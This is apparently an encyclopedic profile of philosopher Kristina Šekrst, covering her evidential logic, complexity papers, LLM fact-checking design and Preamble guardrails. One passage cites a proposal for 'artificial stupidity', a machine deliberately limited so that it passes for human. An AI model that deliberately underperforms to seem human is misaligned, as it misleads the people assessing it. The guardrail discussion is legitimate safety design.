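# Kristina Šekrst: from the logic of evidence to AI hallucinations and machine consciousness

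## Education, posts and the doctoral thesis on evidence in language

Kristina Šekrst, born in Zagreb in 1987, is a philosopher of logic and a machine-learning engineer. She writes about why language models state falsehoods, whether they can know anything, and how people could tell if a machine had a mind. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict, and so produce, language. An AI hallucination is false or unsupported output that such a model presents as fact. Šekrst's *Unjustified untrue “beliefs”* gives the example of a chatbot that dates the Mona Lisa to 1815.

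Šekrst came to questions about AI through grammar. Some languages require speakers to mark how they know what they are saying, and in her doctoral thesis she developed a formal logic of this marking. LLM text has no such marking, so a sentence well supported by the training data looks the same as one with no support. This makes hallucination a natural problem for a logician who studies evidence.

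### Career

Most public information about Šekrst's training comes from her doctoral thesis, *Logička formalizacija evidencije u evidencijalnim jezicima* (“Logical formalization of evidence in evidential languages”) (Šekrst, 2022). In it, she describes herself as the first and only student of comparative linguistics at the University of Zagreb. She also completed cognitive linguistics and the linguistic branch of Croatian studies. Courses with the Zagreb logician Srećko Kovač later turned her towards non-classical logics, and in 2014 she wrote a diploma thesis that applied one of them to evidence in language. Kovač then supervised her doctorate in philosophy, which she received in 2022 from the university's Faculty of Croatian Studies. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists it as *summa cum laude*.

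She worked in industry throughout, and in the thesis acknowledgements she thanks her friends for putting up with a "double life". The CV at the end of the thesis lists a computer-vision project at Visage Technologies, a post as lead developer at KnowIT in Zagreb, and consulting on analytics and machine learning for PlanIt SCM in the San Francisco Bay Area. She also taught Middle Egyptian from 2013, philosophical problems of cosmology and astrobiology from 2014 to 2018, and exercises in academic literacy for Sandro Skansi, her co-author on machine learning.

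The Institute of Philosophy in Zagreb (Institut za filozofiju) describes Šekrst as an associate of the Chair of Turkology at the Faculty of Humanities and Social Sciences. PhilPeople lists her as a researcher and lecturer at the university and the author of *The Illusion Engine* (2025), a book on machine consciousness. The Faculty of Croatian Studies, in *AI-COM project associate at the prestigious AISB conference* (2026), names her as an associate of the AI-COM research project. It reports that she spoke at two symposia on consciousness at the University of Sussex in July 2026 and sat on a panel about the moral status of AI.

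Šekrst's CV gives no years for her linguistics degrees or her jobs in industry. Neither PhilPeople nor the institute gives start dates for her current university posts, and PhilPeople does not name the faculty where she lectures.

Much of her writing has nothing to do with AI. In 2014 she and Igor Uranić published a grammar of ancient Egyptian. Among the papers PhilPeople lists, one applies a scale of deception, from mimicry to learned and intentional deceit, to all living things, including plants. Another rethinks Hume's division between impressions and ideas in light of aphantasia, the inability to form visual images. She has also written on nicknames in crime films, on David Lynch, and on why people too tired for a film will watch six hours of a series. Her work on astrobiology concerns a science of life in the universe that has only one example to study, life on Earth. Several of these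 papers treat as a matter of degree what others see as a yes or a no, and her thesis does the same with evidence.

### What evidentials are

Every language has ways to say where information comes from. English speakers can use “apparently” or “I hear that”, but they may leave them out. In an evidential language, the grammar marks the source with an evidential, much as English grammar marks tense, and in the strictest cases a sentence without one is ungrammatical. Šekrst opens with Tuyuca, a language of Colombia and Brazil with about a thousand speakers, using examples that the linguist Barnes published in 1984. The words *díiga apé-* mean “play soccer”, and the verb takes one of five endings.

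| Form | How the speaker knows that he played soccer |
|---|---|
| *díiga apé-wi* | saw him play |
| *díiga apé-ti* | heard the game but did not see it |
| *díiga apé-yi* | saw traces, such as footprints in the grass |
| *díiga apé-yigɨ* | heard it from someone else |
| *díiga apé-hĩyi* | assumes it from general knowledge of his habits |

An English translator can write “He played soccer” for all five, which loses the difference between them. Šekrst thinks philosophers of language have missed a good deal here. No Indo-European language is a true evidential language, yet she estimates that there are at least as many evidential languages as Indo-European ones.

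Šekrst distinguishes evidentials from expressions of confidence, though linguists disagree about how far the two overlap. A word like "probably" indicates how strong the speaker judges the evidence to be, while an evidential indicates only what kind of evidence there is. In one of her examples, a lama telling the life of the Buddha in Sherpa considers the story the truest of all truths, but he must use the hearsay form throughout because he knows it only from others.

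A sentence can therefore be wrong in two ways. In a story in Tariana, an Amazonian language, a woman uses the hearsay form to say that her husband left, although she watched him leave. Her statement is true, but the evidential is wrong. In another story, a man tells an evil spirit that he did not know what day it was. He uses the correct ending for statements about one's own knowledge, but he is lying.

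### Why some evidence counts for more

Barnes found that Tuyuca speakers rank the endings by the kind of evidence each one marks. Sight comes first, so someone who saw the match keeps the visual ending whatever evidence turns up later. The other senses come next, followed by inference from traces and then hearsay. Assumption comes last, and speakers use it only when they have no other evidence.

Šekrst compares this ranking with those that linguists have drawn up for other languages and proposes a general order:

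1. sight
2. the other senses
3. inference from what the senses show
4. inference from other evidence
5. report

Some of her support comes from unusual usage. In some languages, speakers use the visual ending for a shaman's prophetic dreams but a non-visual one for ordinary people's dreams. Legends take the hearsay form. In Cheyenne, a speaker can say “It's raining, they say, but I don't believe it” without sounding odd. The vocabulary of many languages also links sight to knowledge. For example, the Indo-European root behind Croatian *vidjeti*, “to see”, also gave German *wissen*, “to know”.

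The order is less secure than the logic she builds on it. The linguist Martina Faller doubts that a single order fits all languages and proposes two branches, one based on how many people a report has passed through and the other on how much inference the speaker had to do. Tuyuca itself fits only partly, since its speakers rank hearsay above assumption, while the general order puts all inference above report. Šekrst asks where assumption belongs and admits that the order will not suit every system. She also leaves two rare types of language out of her starting point, one of them known only from Yuchi, where the marked category is hearing. The broad division between direct evidence (the senses) and indirect evidence (inference and report) still holds, and the formal systems need little more than that.

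### A logic with reasons in it

Ordinary epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, can express “the speaker knows that F” but not the speaker's grounds for F. Justification logic, which Sergei Artemov and later Melvin Fitting developed, includes the grounds in the formula. In t:F, F is a statement and t is a justification for it. If F is “he played soccer”, t might be seeing the match and s hearing about it from a neighbour. Then t:F and s:F are both true but express different facts, a distinction Tuyuca also makes.

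The notation comes from mathematics, where t stood for a proof. A proof of F guarantees F, so the logic of proofs contains the principle t:F → F. Šekrst rejects that principle for everyday speech, because a neighbour's word doesn't guarantee that a claim is true. A logic for evidentials must therefore specify which justifications lead to truth, which ones a speaker accepts, and what follows when they are combined. She builds three such systems, each extending the last, and proves that each is sound (everything derivable is true in all its models) and complete (everything true in all its models is derivable).

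**EVL−** is meant for any language in which people can give grounds for what they say. It separates justifications that a speaker accepts (t:ᴬF) from justifications that produce knowledge (t:ᴱF). Only the second kind guarantees that F is true (t:ᴱF → F). A speaker believes F if she accepts some justification for it, and knows F if that justification also produces knowledge. Šekrst derives the usual axioms of the logics of knowledge and belief as theorems from these definitions. On her account, justification could therefore be the basic notion, with knowledge and belief defined in terms of it.

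To derive the principle that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, Šekrst has to assume that anyone who accepts a justification takes it to be one that produces knowledge. She defends this as what a rational speaker would do. Her system idealises speakers on purpose, so the assumption does not have to describe real ones, but it leaves out some ordinary cases. For example, a person can accept a weather forecast well enough to carry an umbrella without thinking that it amounts to knowledge.

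The assumption fits an ideal speaker better than a real one. Šekrst points out a related tension. Her treatment of the senses draws on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. On that view, a person can know a theorem on a mathematician's authority without knowing that she knows it.

**EVL** is for evidential languages proper. It adds two labels, Dt for "t is direct" and It for "t is indirect", and every justification has exactly one of them. Anything a speaker infers is indirect, even if she starts from what she saw. In a Tibetan example, a man with amnesia finds a list that pairs the name Tashi with New York. He knows that he is Tashi, so he concludes that he went to New York. Tibetan has a special form for what people know about themselves at first hand, but he cannot use it for his own journey because he only inferred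 it.

The central axiom of EVL is that direct justifications are accepted and produce knowledge: (Dt ∧ t:F) → (t:ᴬF ∧ t:ᴱF). Suppose Ana saw a man play, and a neighbour tells her that he did not. Her seeing him is a direct justification t for F, the claim that he played, so t:ᴱF holds and F is true. Ana also accepts t, and another axiom rules out accepting justifications for both F and its negation. The neighbour's report is therefore still a justification, but not one that Ana accepts.

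Now suppose that she saw his twin instead. Her seeing cannot count as direct, because the axiom would then make it true that he played, which is false. A Tuyuca speaker in her place would still use the visual ending, which covers mistaken seeing too, whereas EVL describes only successful seeing. Šekrst names hallucination as a counterexample and replies that she is describing the normal, idealised use of language. That is a fair choice for a grammar of evidence, but it means that the logic assumes a source is reliable and cannot test whether it is.

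EVL+ adds a ranking of evidence and uses Tibetan as its worked example. Hts means that t ranks above s. It holds when t is direct evidence, s is indirect evidence and both support the same statement. For Tuyuca, this would rank the seen and heard endings above the other three, without ordering the endings within each group. Šekrst sketches a finer ranking, with a separate label for each kind of evidence and a rule for each pair, but the system she proves sound and complete has only two classes, direct and indirect.

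### Kovač and Bošković

Kovač influenced the thesis's subject as well as supervising it. Šekrst recalls that in 2013 he told her about a link Yuri Gurevich had drawn between justification and evidential languages. Gurevich and Kovač had both spoken at a logic congress in Rio de Janeiro that April. Gurevich was interested in authorisation and did not work with linguistics or justification logic, so she saw room for a first study that joined them. In *Publications (selected)*, Kovač lists her as one of the four doctoral students on Logic, Concepts, and Communication, the project he led from 2015 to 2017.

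In 2014 Kovač published a paper on justification logic in the work of Ruđer Bošković, the eighteenth-century physicist and philosopher from Dubrovnik. Bošković's reasons for a general law differ in strength and in where an argument may use them. As Šekrst summarises Kovač's analysis, they include deductive evidence, confirmation in every case that observation can decide, confirmation in a large number of cases, conjecture and analogy. She compares this typology to her own ranking of web sources, which runs from scientific papers down to unverified blogs, and adds that the ranking could also mimic the strength of evidentials. Evidentials differ from Bošković's typology, though, because he treats a large number of confirmations as a kind of reason in its own right, while a Tuyuca speaker cannot switch to the visual ending however many rumours they have heard.

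### From grammar to machines

Šekrst (2017) made an early link to computing in *Formalizing Inferential Evidentiality*, a talk in Dubrovnik, proposing that justification logic could help machines learn rules and concepts in natural language. In the thesis, Šekrst makes more specific suggestions. When the same statement appears with several evidentials, a translation program could give priority to the strongest. A program processing news or scientific text in an evidential language could count the weak markers and warn that many of the claims may fall short of knowledge. Šekrst reports no trial of these proposals.

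Šekrst's own example of the lama is a problem for the counting idea. Speakers use the hearsay form for what they learned from other people, however reliable those people are, so a history based on sound testimony could score as badly as gossip. She sees a similar mistake in the work of Su, Huang and Chen, who tried in 2010 to train models to detect trustworthy text. They sorted English words into four grades of credibility and put “infer” and “assume” in the lowest. Šekrst objects that they confused evidence with confidence, and that no logician or linguist could accept ranking inference lowest.

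LLMs pose a different difficulty because the source is missing from the start. Šekrst returns to the five Tuyuca sentences and asks whether training data, or the way engineers process it, could carry degrees of justification. Training data includes both scientific papers and social media posts, which do not deserve equal weight. Labels marking these degrees are hard to add to an existing model, but they could also be attached to the material used in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). RAG gives a model material from an outside source, so that the answer can draw on it or a checker can compare the two. A program can grade a retrieved page by its source because the page has an address.

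## Computational complexity and machine learning: the work with Sandro Skansi

Sandro Skansi is a philosopher at the University of Zagreb's Faculty of Croatian Studies who, like Šekrst, has worked as a programmer. He wrote the undergraduate textbook *Introduction to Deep Learning* and edited the collection *Guide to Deep Learning Basics* (2020), for which he and two colleagues traced a lost Croatian program for machine translation. Šekrst wrote one of its chapters alone. She and Skansi then wrote several papers together, including one on telephone data with Marko Kardum, another contributor to the collection.

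Her thesis was about the grounds a speaker has for a statement, while much of her work with Skansi is about how much computation it takes to reach an answer.

### AI-complete problems

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work grows as the input grows. In a small version of a problem from one of the joint papers, a conference organiser has five guests, A to E, and beds for three. A does not get along with B or C, and D does not get along with E. The organiser wants to pick three guests who all get along. There are ten possible groups, and B, C and D will do. Checking that answer takes only a look at three pairs. With hundreds of guests and many more beds, checking a proposed group is still quick, but there are far too many groups to try them all.

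NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n². P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Exponential running times grow much faster. In Šekrst's example, a program that needs 2ⁿ hours takes about 43 days when n is 10 and almost 120 years when n is 20. When she published the chapter in 2020, nobody knew whether P and NP were the same class.

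A polynomial-time reduction quickly translates one problem into another. For example, the organiser can list the seven pairs who do get along and look for a clique, a group of people who are all linked to each other, with three members. Making the new list takes one step per pair, so any fast method for finding cliques would also give the organiser a fast way to house the guests. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP reduces to it in this way.

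In *AI-Completeness*, Šekrst (2020) looks for the same structure in AI. Researchers had long used “AI-complete”, a term she credits to Fanya Montalvo, for problems so hard that solving one would amount to building a machine with human-like intelligence. In 2012 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a definition based on a hypothetical Human Oracle that can compute anything any human mind can. A problem is AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and a polynomial-time algorithm can convert every other AI problem into it.

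Yampolskiy's main example is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The oracle can pass it, since people can. Any other problem the oracle can solve can be posed as a question in the conversation, and the reply is the solution. Chess fails the second condition because a starting position on a standard board can encode only a limited amount of information.

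The definition has the same form as NP-completeness but lacks a comparable mathematical basis. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved that every NP problem reduces to Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the question of whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. They could prove this because a machine can check a solution to any NP problem within a known number of steps, and a formula can describe that machine. Nobody has such a description of all human minds together, since people's abilities change as they learn and people often disagree. Šekrst acknowledges that AI-complete problems still lack a full mathematical definition.

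The Turing test is a problematic example because a machine passes by seeming human, which can mean giving a worse answer than the oracle would. Šekrst cites a proposal by Michaël Trazzi and Yampolskiy for “artificial stupidity”, which would limit a machine's computing power so that it resembles a person. A machine limited this way could pass the test and still fail at many problems that the best human minds can solve.

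Šekrst herself argues that AI does not need exact solutions. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that training even a network of three nodes is NP-complete, yet engineers train far larger ones by settling for weights that are good enough. People similarly find close to the shortest route in the travelling-salesman problem without checking every route. She asks why anyone should demand more of AI than of the humans it is measured against.

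This is a good reply to anyone who takes NP-completeness as proof that AI is impossible. But it weakens the idea that solving one AI-complete problem would solve the rest. Reductions guarantee that exact solutions carry over, but generally not approximate ones, so a nearly correct solution to one problem can become a useless solution to another.

Her example of CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, shows the difficulty. In 2003 Luis von Ahn and colleagues argued that a program that read them well could be used to solve an unsolved AI problem. By 2018 Guixin Ye and colleagues had a program that solved them with 100% accuracy on several sites, taking a twentieth of a second per CAPTCHA. Šekrst treats this as an AI-hard problem solved without a human. But the program did not offer a fast way to solve every other AI problem, as it would have if reading CAPTCHAs were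 AI-hard in Yampolskiy's sense.

She also reports that he suggested a further class, the consciousness-complete problems, in which the oracle's only output is a new inner state. The analogy with NP is weakest here, because solutions to NP problems must be checkable and an outsider can't check an inner state.

### What a computation costs

Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, complain that philosophers ask whether a machine could compute what a mind does and ignore how long it would take. In their example, there are 400 guests and 100 beds. They put the number of possible groups of 100 at 3 × 10²⁷, enough to keep a very fast supercomputer busy for more than 30 years. The correct figure is about 2 × 10⁹⁶, so trying every group would take far longer than they say. But a huge number of candidates doesn't by itself make a problem hard, because a clever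 method may avoid trying them all.

Šekrst and Skansi start from the Church-Turing thesis, which they quote as "Anything computable is computable by a Turing machine". A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The usual wording, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, covers only effective computations, roughly those a person could carry out by following rules step by step. They replace "computable" with "solvable", so that anything solvable is solvable by a Turing machine. In their view, minds do not compute, but both minds and computers solve problems.

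Šekrst and Skansi consider a possible counterexample: a person might console someone who is sad without following any procedure. They reply that success by accident is not a solution. A lottery win may clear someone's debts, and a program that prints random numbers from 0 to 18 will sometimes give the correct sum of two digits, but neither is a method. This doesn't settle the case, because some people are reliably good at consoling others, so their success is no accident, even if nobody can write down how they do it. If solving requires a step-by-step procedure, the new thesis adds little to the old one. If it does not, Šekrst and Skansi need to show that a Turing machine could do whatever the consoler does, which they have not done.

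Their best material is on lookup tables. A child who multiplies 771 by 81 remembers that 7 times 8 is 56 and works out the rest, but a child who had memorised every product of two- and three-digit numbers would have nothing to work out. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson applies this to conversation. People decide that someone is conscious after a limited exchange, so a table could in principle list every possible exchange of that length with a suitable reply to each. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but it is finite, so a Turing machine could use it to pass for a person. Computability alone therefore cannot distinguish a mind from a very large lookup table.

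Šekrst and Skansi hold that such a table computes but does not solve, because a real solution must also be efficient and self-sufficient. This changes what they mean by solving. They introduced it as more general than computing, but now some computations don't count as solving.

Šekrst and Skansi use the table against John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese answering Chinese questions by following instructions, and argued that manipulating symbols is not understanding. Following Ian Parberry, they object that the room is impossible. Its table grows exponentially with the length of the questions, so nobody inside could answer in a reasonable time, and no one outside would mistake the room for a Chinese speaker.

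This argument works against a room that contains a table of answers. In her 2020 chapter, however, Šekrst describes Searle's computer as following a program, and a program can be far smaller than a table of its answers. LLMs already hold conversations in Chinese at normal speed, so Searle can replace the room with an LLM and ask again whether it understands anything. Aaronson's reply is that a compact program that talked so well would probably need something like learning and reasoning, which a table does not need.

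Šekrst and Skansi also argue that time matters more than memory. A program can reuse memory but not time, and people are more inclined to see intelligence in a quick answer from thousands of computers than in a slow one from a single machine. The two conclude that polynomial-time computation is not enough for consciousness, since a calculator does it too, but seems necessary "for selected problems". The remark about quick answers concerns when people attribute a mind to something, which may differ from when it has one. The distinction between polynomial and exponential time also concerns inputs that grow without limit, while conversations are short. A better growth rate may not help with short inputs. In an example from Šekrst's own chapter, the multiplication method with the best growth rate known in 2019 beats its rivals only for numbers with more than 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ digits.

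One of their claims is mistaken. They say that a fast solution to an NP-complete problem would matter for AI because it could help solve many others, perhaps even write poems, while a fast way to find the shortest travelling-salesman route would not. But anyone who can find the shortest route can also tell whether it is below a given length, which is the NP-complete version of the problem. A fast way to find the shortest route would therefore help with all the same problems. It would help with poems only if a computer could quickly check whether a poem is good. In a later version of *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, they tightened the definition of NP-hard but kept this claim and the wrong number of groups.

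### Essential attributes and useful ones

A thing must have its essential properties but could lack its accidental ones. A dog, for example, needs some biological origin but not brown fur. Marcello Pelillo and others have argued that machine learning follows an essentialist tradition, because a classifier picks out the features that place an object in a category. In *Machine learning and essentialism* (2022), Šekrst and Skansi accept that this description fits some methods but deny that it reveals anything about nature.

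It fits best when people choose the features. A programmer might list pointed ears, four legs and fur for a program that recognises dogs. The list resembles a definition, and it fails as definitions often do, by including cats and excluding dogs with floppy ears.

Similarity-based methods don't need such a list. They place objects in a space where distance stands for difference and group the ones that are close together. Šekrst and Skansi compare this to Eleanor Rosch's prototype theory, in which category membership comes in degrees and a sparrow is a more typical bird than a penguin. A green apple is closer to a red apple than a strawberry is, even though the strawberry is also red.

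Deep learning, in which networks with many layers learn their own features, fits essentialism worst. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark on the horse pictures. The watermark has nothing to do with what makes an animal a horse, but it worked as a feature on those pictures. Šekrst and Skansi call this “accidentalism”.

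They conclude that the success of machine learning is no evidence that essences exist. In supervised learning, people label the examples, so the categories come from the labels. Unsupervised learning has no labels, but people still interpret the groups that the program finds. An essentialist could answer that arbitrary labels would not carry over to new pictures, so the data must contain some real pattern. The watermark is a good reply, because it was a real pattern too.

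The paper is inconsistent about unsupervised learning. In the abstract, Šekrst and Skansi link it to essentialism, but in the body they say that similarity-based approaches suit it better, which fits their argument. They were more ambitious in the abstract of a talk with the same title, where they set out to establish an essentialist position for both machine learning and deep learning.

### Cybernetics and its language

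Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics in the 1940s as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Role of Process Ontology in Cybernetics* (2021), Skansi and Šekrst redefine it as the study of analogies between processes and argue that two analogous processes are the same process in two materials.

Addition in a mind and addition in a computer contain the same symbolic part, so Skansi and Šekrst separate it out as its own process. They then separate any symbolic part that the remainders share, and repeat this until only “adhesive” steps are left, which connect the symbols to neurons in the mind and to circuits in the computer. Everything symbolic is then a single process. They say the same of a person and a machine that both tag a photograph “Cat”.

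The argument rests on a principle of compositionality. If someone can describe a process as a set of subprocesses that together give the same outputs for the same inputs, then the composition is the same process as the original. A critic could say that this principle assumes much of what the argument is meant to prove. The cat example also shows a gap, because processes can arrive at the same label through steps that have nothing in common.

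The idea that two processes are the same if their inputs and outputs match is also in tension with their paper on complexity. A lookup table and a child who calculates can give the same product for every pair of numbers, so by this standard they are doing the same thing, but the paper depends on their doing different things.

Skansi and Šekrst also look at how cybernetic vocabulary spread. Soviet ideologues first attacked cybernetics for giving computers the role in history that Marxism reserved for people, but Soviet scientists later presented it as compatible with Marxism. The historian Slava Gerovitch called its language of information, feedback and control “cyberspeak”. *Newspeak and Cyberspeak*, a 2024 handbook chapter that PhilPeople lists among Šekrst's publications without naming its authors, compares this language with newspeak, in which the choice of word expresses approval or condemnation.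 For example, only a foreigner could be called a “spy”, while a Russian who spied was a “patriot”. Cyberspeak, by contrast, describes humans, animals and machines in the same terms, and the chapter traces what remains of it in modern science.

### Finding households with logic

Telecom companies want to know which customers live together. In *A Different Approach for Clique and Household Analysis in Synthetic Telecom Data*, Skansi, Šekrst and Kardum (2020) look for these households without using machine learning. They treat a household as a clique in the record of calls and turn the search for cliques into a SAT problem.

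A simple translation gives each customer a variable that is true if that customer belongs to the group. For every two customers who have never called each other, the formula includes a condition that they are not both in the group. Further conditions set the group's size. Bright demonstrates the general approach in *Clique Finding with SAT*, using the mathematics program Maple. Skansi and colleagues developed their own encoding, which they describe as more efficient than an earlier one for bank records.

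They solved the formulas with DPLL, a classic algorithm described in Chvalovský's *Logical reasoning and programming* (2025). If only one variable can still make a condition true, the program sets that variable accordingly and simplifies the rest of the formula. If a variable appears only in positive form, the program sets it to true, and if it appears only in negated form, to false. When neither rule applies, the program guesses a variable's value and, if that leads to a contradiction, goes back and tries the other value.

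SAT is NP-complete, but this does not rule the method out. Triester notes in *SAT solving with MiniSat* that modern solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables. Skansi and colleagues suggest replacing DPLL with a more advanced solver.

They used artificial data because of EU privacy law. Their abstract gives no figures for accuracy or speed and no comparison with machine learning. Real households would be a harder test, because a couple who live together may seldom phone each other, while colleagues in a small office may all do so. One missing call is also enough to break a clique. The method's advantage is that anyone can check its answer against the call records, pair by pair, which is much harder with a neural network's prediction.

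### The deep-learning textbook

Skansi's textbook is due for a second edition, *Introduction to Deep Learning: Neural Networks, Large Language Models and Agentic AI*. In June 2026, PhilPeople still listed it among Šekrst's publications as forthcoming from Springer Nature, without naming the authors. The new edition keeps the first edition's material and adds the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, and the steps of training an LLM. It also covers low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to adapt a trained model with little computation by adjusting a small number of added weights, and teaches prompt engineering through real-life cases involving guardrails, the checks on what goes into or comes out of a model.

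## Two designs for checking what a model says: justification logic and the Preamble guardrails

Šekrst has worked on two ways to check an LLM's output. *Unjustified untrue “beliefs”*, which she wrote in December 2023, describes a program that looks up factual claims on the web and grades the sites it finds. At Preamble, an AI security company, she led the engineering for a system of guardrails that users write themselves.

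### The operations of justification logic

Šekrst argues that a model's confidence in an answer says little about the reliability of the data behind it, because LLMs choose all their outputs, including false ones, for their high probability. She wants a proof checker instead, with operations taken from justification logic, the basis of her thesis. In the checker, as in the thesis, t:F means that t is a justification for F.

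| Operation | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Application | s:(F → G) → (t:F → [s·t]:G) | If s justifies “if F, then G” and t justifies F, then s and t applied together justify G. |
| Sum | s:F → [s+t]:F and t:F → [s+t]:F | Pooled reasons justify whatever either of them justified alone. |
| Positive Introspection | t:F → !t:(t:F) | If t justifies F, then !t justifies the claim that it does. |
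| Negative Introspection | ¬t:F → ?t:(¬t:F) | If t does not justify F, then ?t justifies the claim that it does not. |

A referee's report that a published proof is correct is an example of !t. Mathematical proofs have nothing like ?t, because ?t would have to be a single proof of infinitely many statements, one for every F that t fails to prove.

As in her thesis, Šekrst rejects factivity (t:F → F) for everyday sources, because it would make any claim justified by a social media post true. She adds that even many justifications don't guarantee that a claim is true, because LLMs learn from an internet full of fake news and common misconceptions.

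### Grading the sources

The checking procedure comes from a 2023 paper by Varshney and colleagues. After the model writes each sentence, their program picks out the important concepts, finds those the model generated with low confidence, and turns them into questions for a web search. If the sentence turns out to be wrong, the program corrects it using the search results before the model writes the next one.

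In their example, a model generating an article about the physician John Russell Reynolds writes that he was born in London in 1820 and studied medicine at the University of London. The concepts to check are London, 1820, medicine and the University of London. To check London, the program can generate the question of whether Reynolds was born there, or where he was born.

Šekrst proposes attaching a justification to each of these concepts and grading it from t1 to t5 by its source. She doesn't trust search rankings by themselves because people can manipulate them, as when pranksters got Google to return George W. Bush for the search “miserable failure”.

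| Grade | Sources | Šekrst's comments |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | Scientific papers, government pages, Britannica Online | The public cannot edit them, but they may be out of date |
| t2 | Wikipedia and similar sites | Anyone can edit them, so a program could compare versions from different dates |
| t3 | Established news outlets | Known for accurate reporting |
| t4 | Social media | Users write the content |
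| t5 | Blogs, forums, personal sites | No history of fact-checking |

If p is the claim that Reynolds was born in London, a program that found support for it on Wikipedia would record t2:p instead of t:p. Šekrst's sample Python code for the grading extracts the domain from a page's address and looks it up in a list of graded domains. Any domain not on the list gets a sixth grade, t6.

Šekrst's sample search result is a Wikipedia entry whose snippet gives Reynolds's birth date as April 10, 1854, while the model's sentence gives 1820. The code reads only the page's address, so it would return t2 even though the page contradicts the claim. The sample is a mock-up (its search address is for Mount Rainier), but a real search could turn up the same kind of conflict. She relies on the question-answering step from Varshney and colleagues to compare the page with the claim. If that step fails, a high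 grade makes the mistake look better supported than it is.

Domains are also a coarse measure. A newspaper publishes reporting and opinion columns on one site, and a university's domain may host research papers next to students' personal pages. The code also needs an exact match, so an entry for wikipedia.org would not cover en.wikipedia.org. A blog gets t5 only if someone has listed it, and most of the web would end up in t6, below the unverified sites on the list.

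### What the logic adds

Šekrst gives each of the four operations a task in the checker, but most of these tasks need rules that the logic does not contain.

For Sum, she suggests that two t2 justifications for the same claim could bring it closer to t1, and that enough lower-grade ones could promote it fully. The axioms don't support this, because [s+t]:F follows from s:F alone, whatever t is. If s is a book about Abraham Lincoln's height and t is a football report, s+t still justifies the claim that Lincoln was tall, although the report adds nothing. Promotion is therefore a new rule, and it would need to check whether the sources are independent, because many sites copy from Wikipedia. It is also hard to reconcile with Šekrst's own warning that the number of justifications is not a reliable sign of truth. She compares promotion to Bošković's confirmation in a large number of cases, but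 websites that repeat the same mistake don't count as separate cases.

Application is meant to save searches. If the program has already stored a high-grade justification for "if F, then G" and another for F, Šekrst says it can skip the search for G, since the logic guarantees it. But the logic guarantees only that the combined justification, s·t, justifies G. Without factivity, G may still be false, and the axiom assigns no grade to s·t. G could be given the lower of the two grades, but even that would be too high. If each source is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only 81% of the time. Šekrst's thesis was stricter and counted inferences as indirect evidence, however good their starting point was. She expects Application to help rarely with simple prompts, and more often with questions such as whether smoking causes cancer.

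For Positive Introspection, Šekrst would repeat the grading with another search engine and compare the results. But both engines may return the same Wikipedia page, with the same errors. If the other engine finds a different page, the program has another reason for F. That is closer to Sum. A better counterpart of !t would be a check that the page supports the claim, which the grading code lacks.

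She would use Negative Introspection when a search returns a plain "no", but this confuses two situations. A page that denies F is a justification for the opposite claim, written t:¬F. Negative Introspection concerns ¬t:F, which means that t is not a justification for F. For example, a page about Mount Rainier gives no reason to think that Reynolds was born in London or anywhere else.

Šekrst doesn't set a minimum grade for showing an answer to the user, or say what happens when a t1 source and a t3 source disagree. She reports no experiment, so it is unknown whether grading the sources would catch more false statements than the web search alone, or whether the gain would be worth the extra computation. The simplest part of the design, showing the reader where the support for each claim comes from, is probably the most useful. It needs only the list of domains, not the four operations.

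The paper belongs to a volume in honour of Kovač, who supervised her thesis. PhilPeople still listed it as forthcoming in June 2026. The indiePubs bookseller page *Logic, Knowledge, and Tradition* (2026) gives the volume's publication date as 20 August 2026.

### Šekrst's work at Preamble

A program can check facts against outside sources. Šekrst's work at Preamble deals instead with questions about values, such as whether a chatbot should discuss religion with a customer. She and her co-authors call their guardrails an ethical form of RAG, in which the outside material is a set of rules the user chooses.

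According to Preamble's *About Us*, the company was founded in 2021 and is based in Pittsburgh. Jeremy McHugh, a cybersecurity specialist and US Air Force veteran, is its founder and CEO, and Jonathan Cefalù is a co-founder. Kersting's *Pittsburgh Founder* describes a service that lets customers build safety policies on top of an LLM and share them in a marketplace. According to TFiR's *Preamble AI Trust Platform Features AI Assistant with Customizable Guardrails*, which is company publicity, users don't need to code, can try out guardrails with models from OpenAI or Mistral, and can watch their organisation's inputs and outputs on a dashboard in real time.

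*AI Ethics by Design* (Šekrst, McHugh and Cefalù 2024) sets out the ideas behind the platform. Šekrst drafted the paper and led the engineering part, while McHugh and Cefalù contributed to the framework and the prototype. The paper lists Šekrst's affiliation under the title as the University of Zagreb, but in the declaration of interests the authors state that they are affiliated with Preamble and that the paper describes its product. Neither the paper nor the company's page gives dates for her work there. PhilPeople lists the paper without a journal or publisher.

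### Rules, policies and assistants

Šekrst and colleagues begin with three existing tools, which they consider too rigid for organisations with their own legal and ethical requirements. NeMo Guardrails compares a user's prompt with stored examples and can keep a conversation on a set path. Llama Guard is a model trained to sort prompts and replies into risk categories, such as violence or self-harm. Guardrails AI wraps an LLM in checks that follow a written specification.

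In an open review, *Review of: “AI Ethics by Design”*, Agbese (2025) objects that the paper gives no citations for several of these criticisms. The objection is fair. The paper also weakens the contrast by describing Llama Guard as able to take categories from the user and Guardrails AI as customisable. It describes most guardrails as concentrating on output, although Llama Guard screens input too. Its strongest point is about ease of use, since few people can retrain a model to reflect their values.

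Their own framework has three types of rule:

- Static rules look for fixed patterns, such as email addresses, phone numbers or US Social Security numbers.
- Natural-language rules are plain instructions, such as to avoid talking about religion. Unlike a system prompt, the standing instruction that guides a model's replies, they can also apply to what the user types.
- Classifier rules use a model trained on examples of what to allow and what to deny. The user can supply the examples, take a public dataset or have an LLM generate more.

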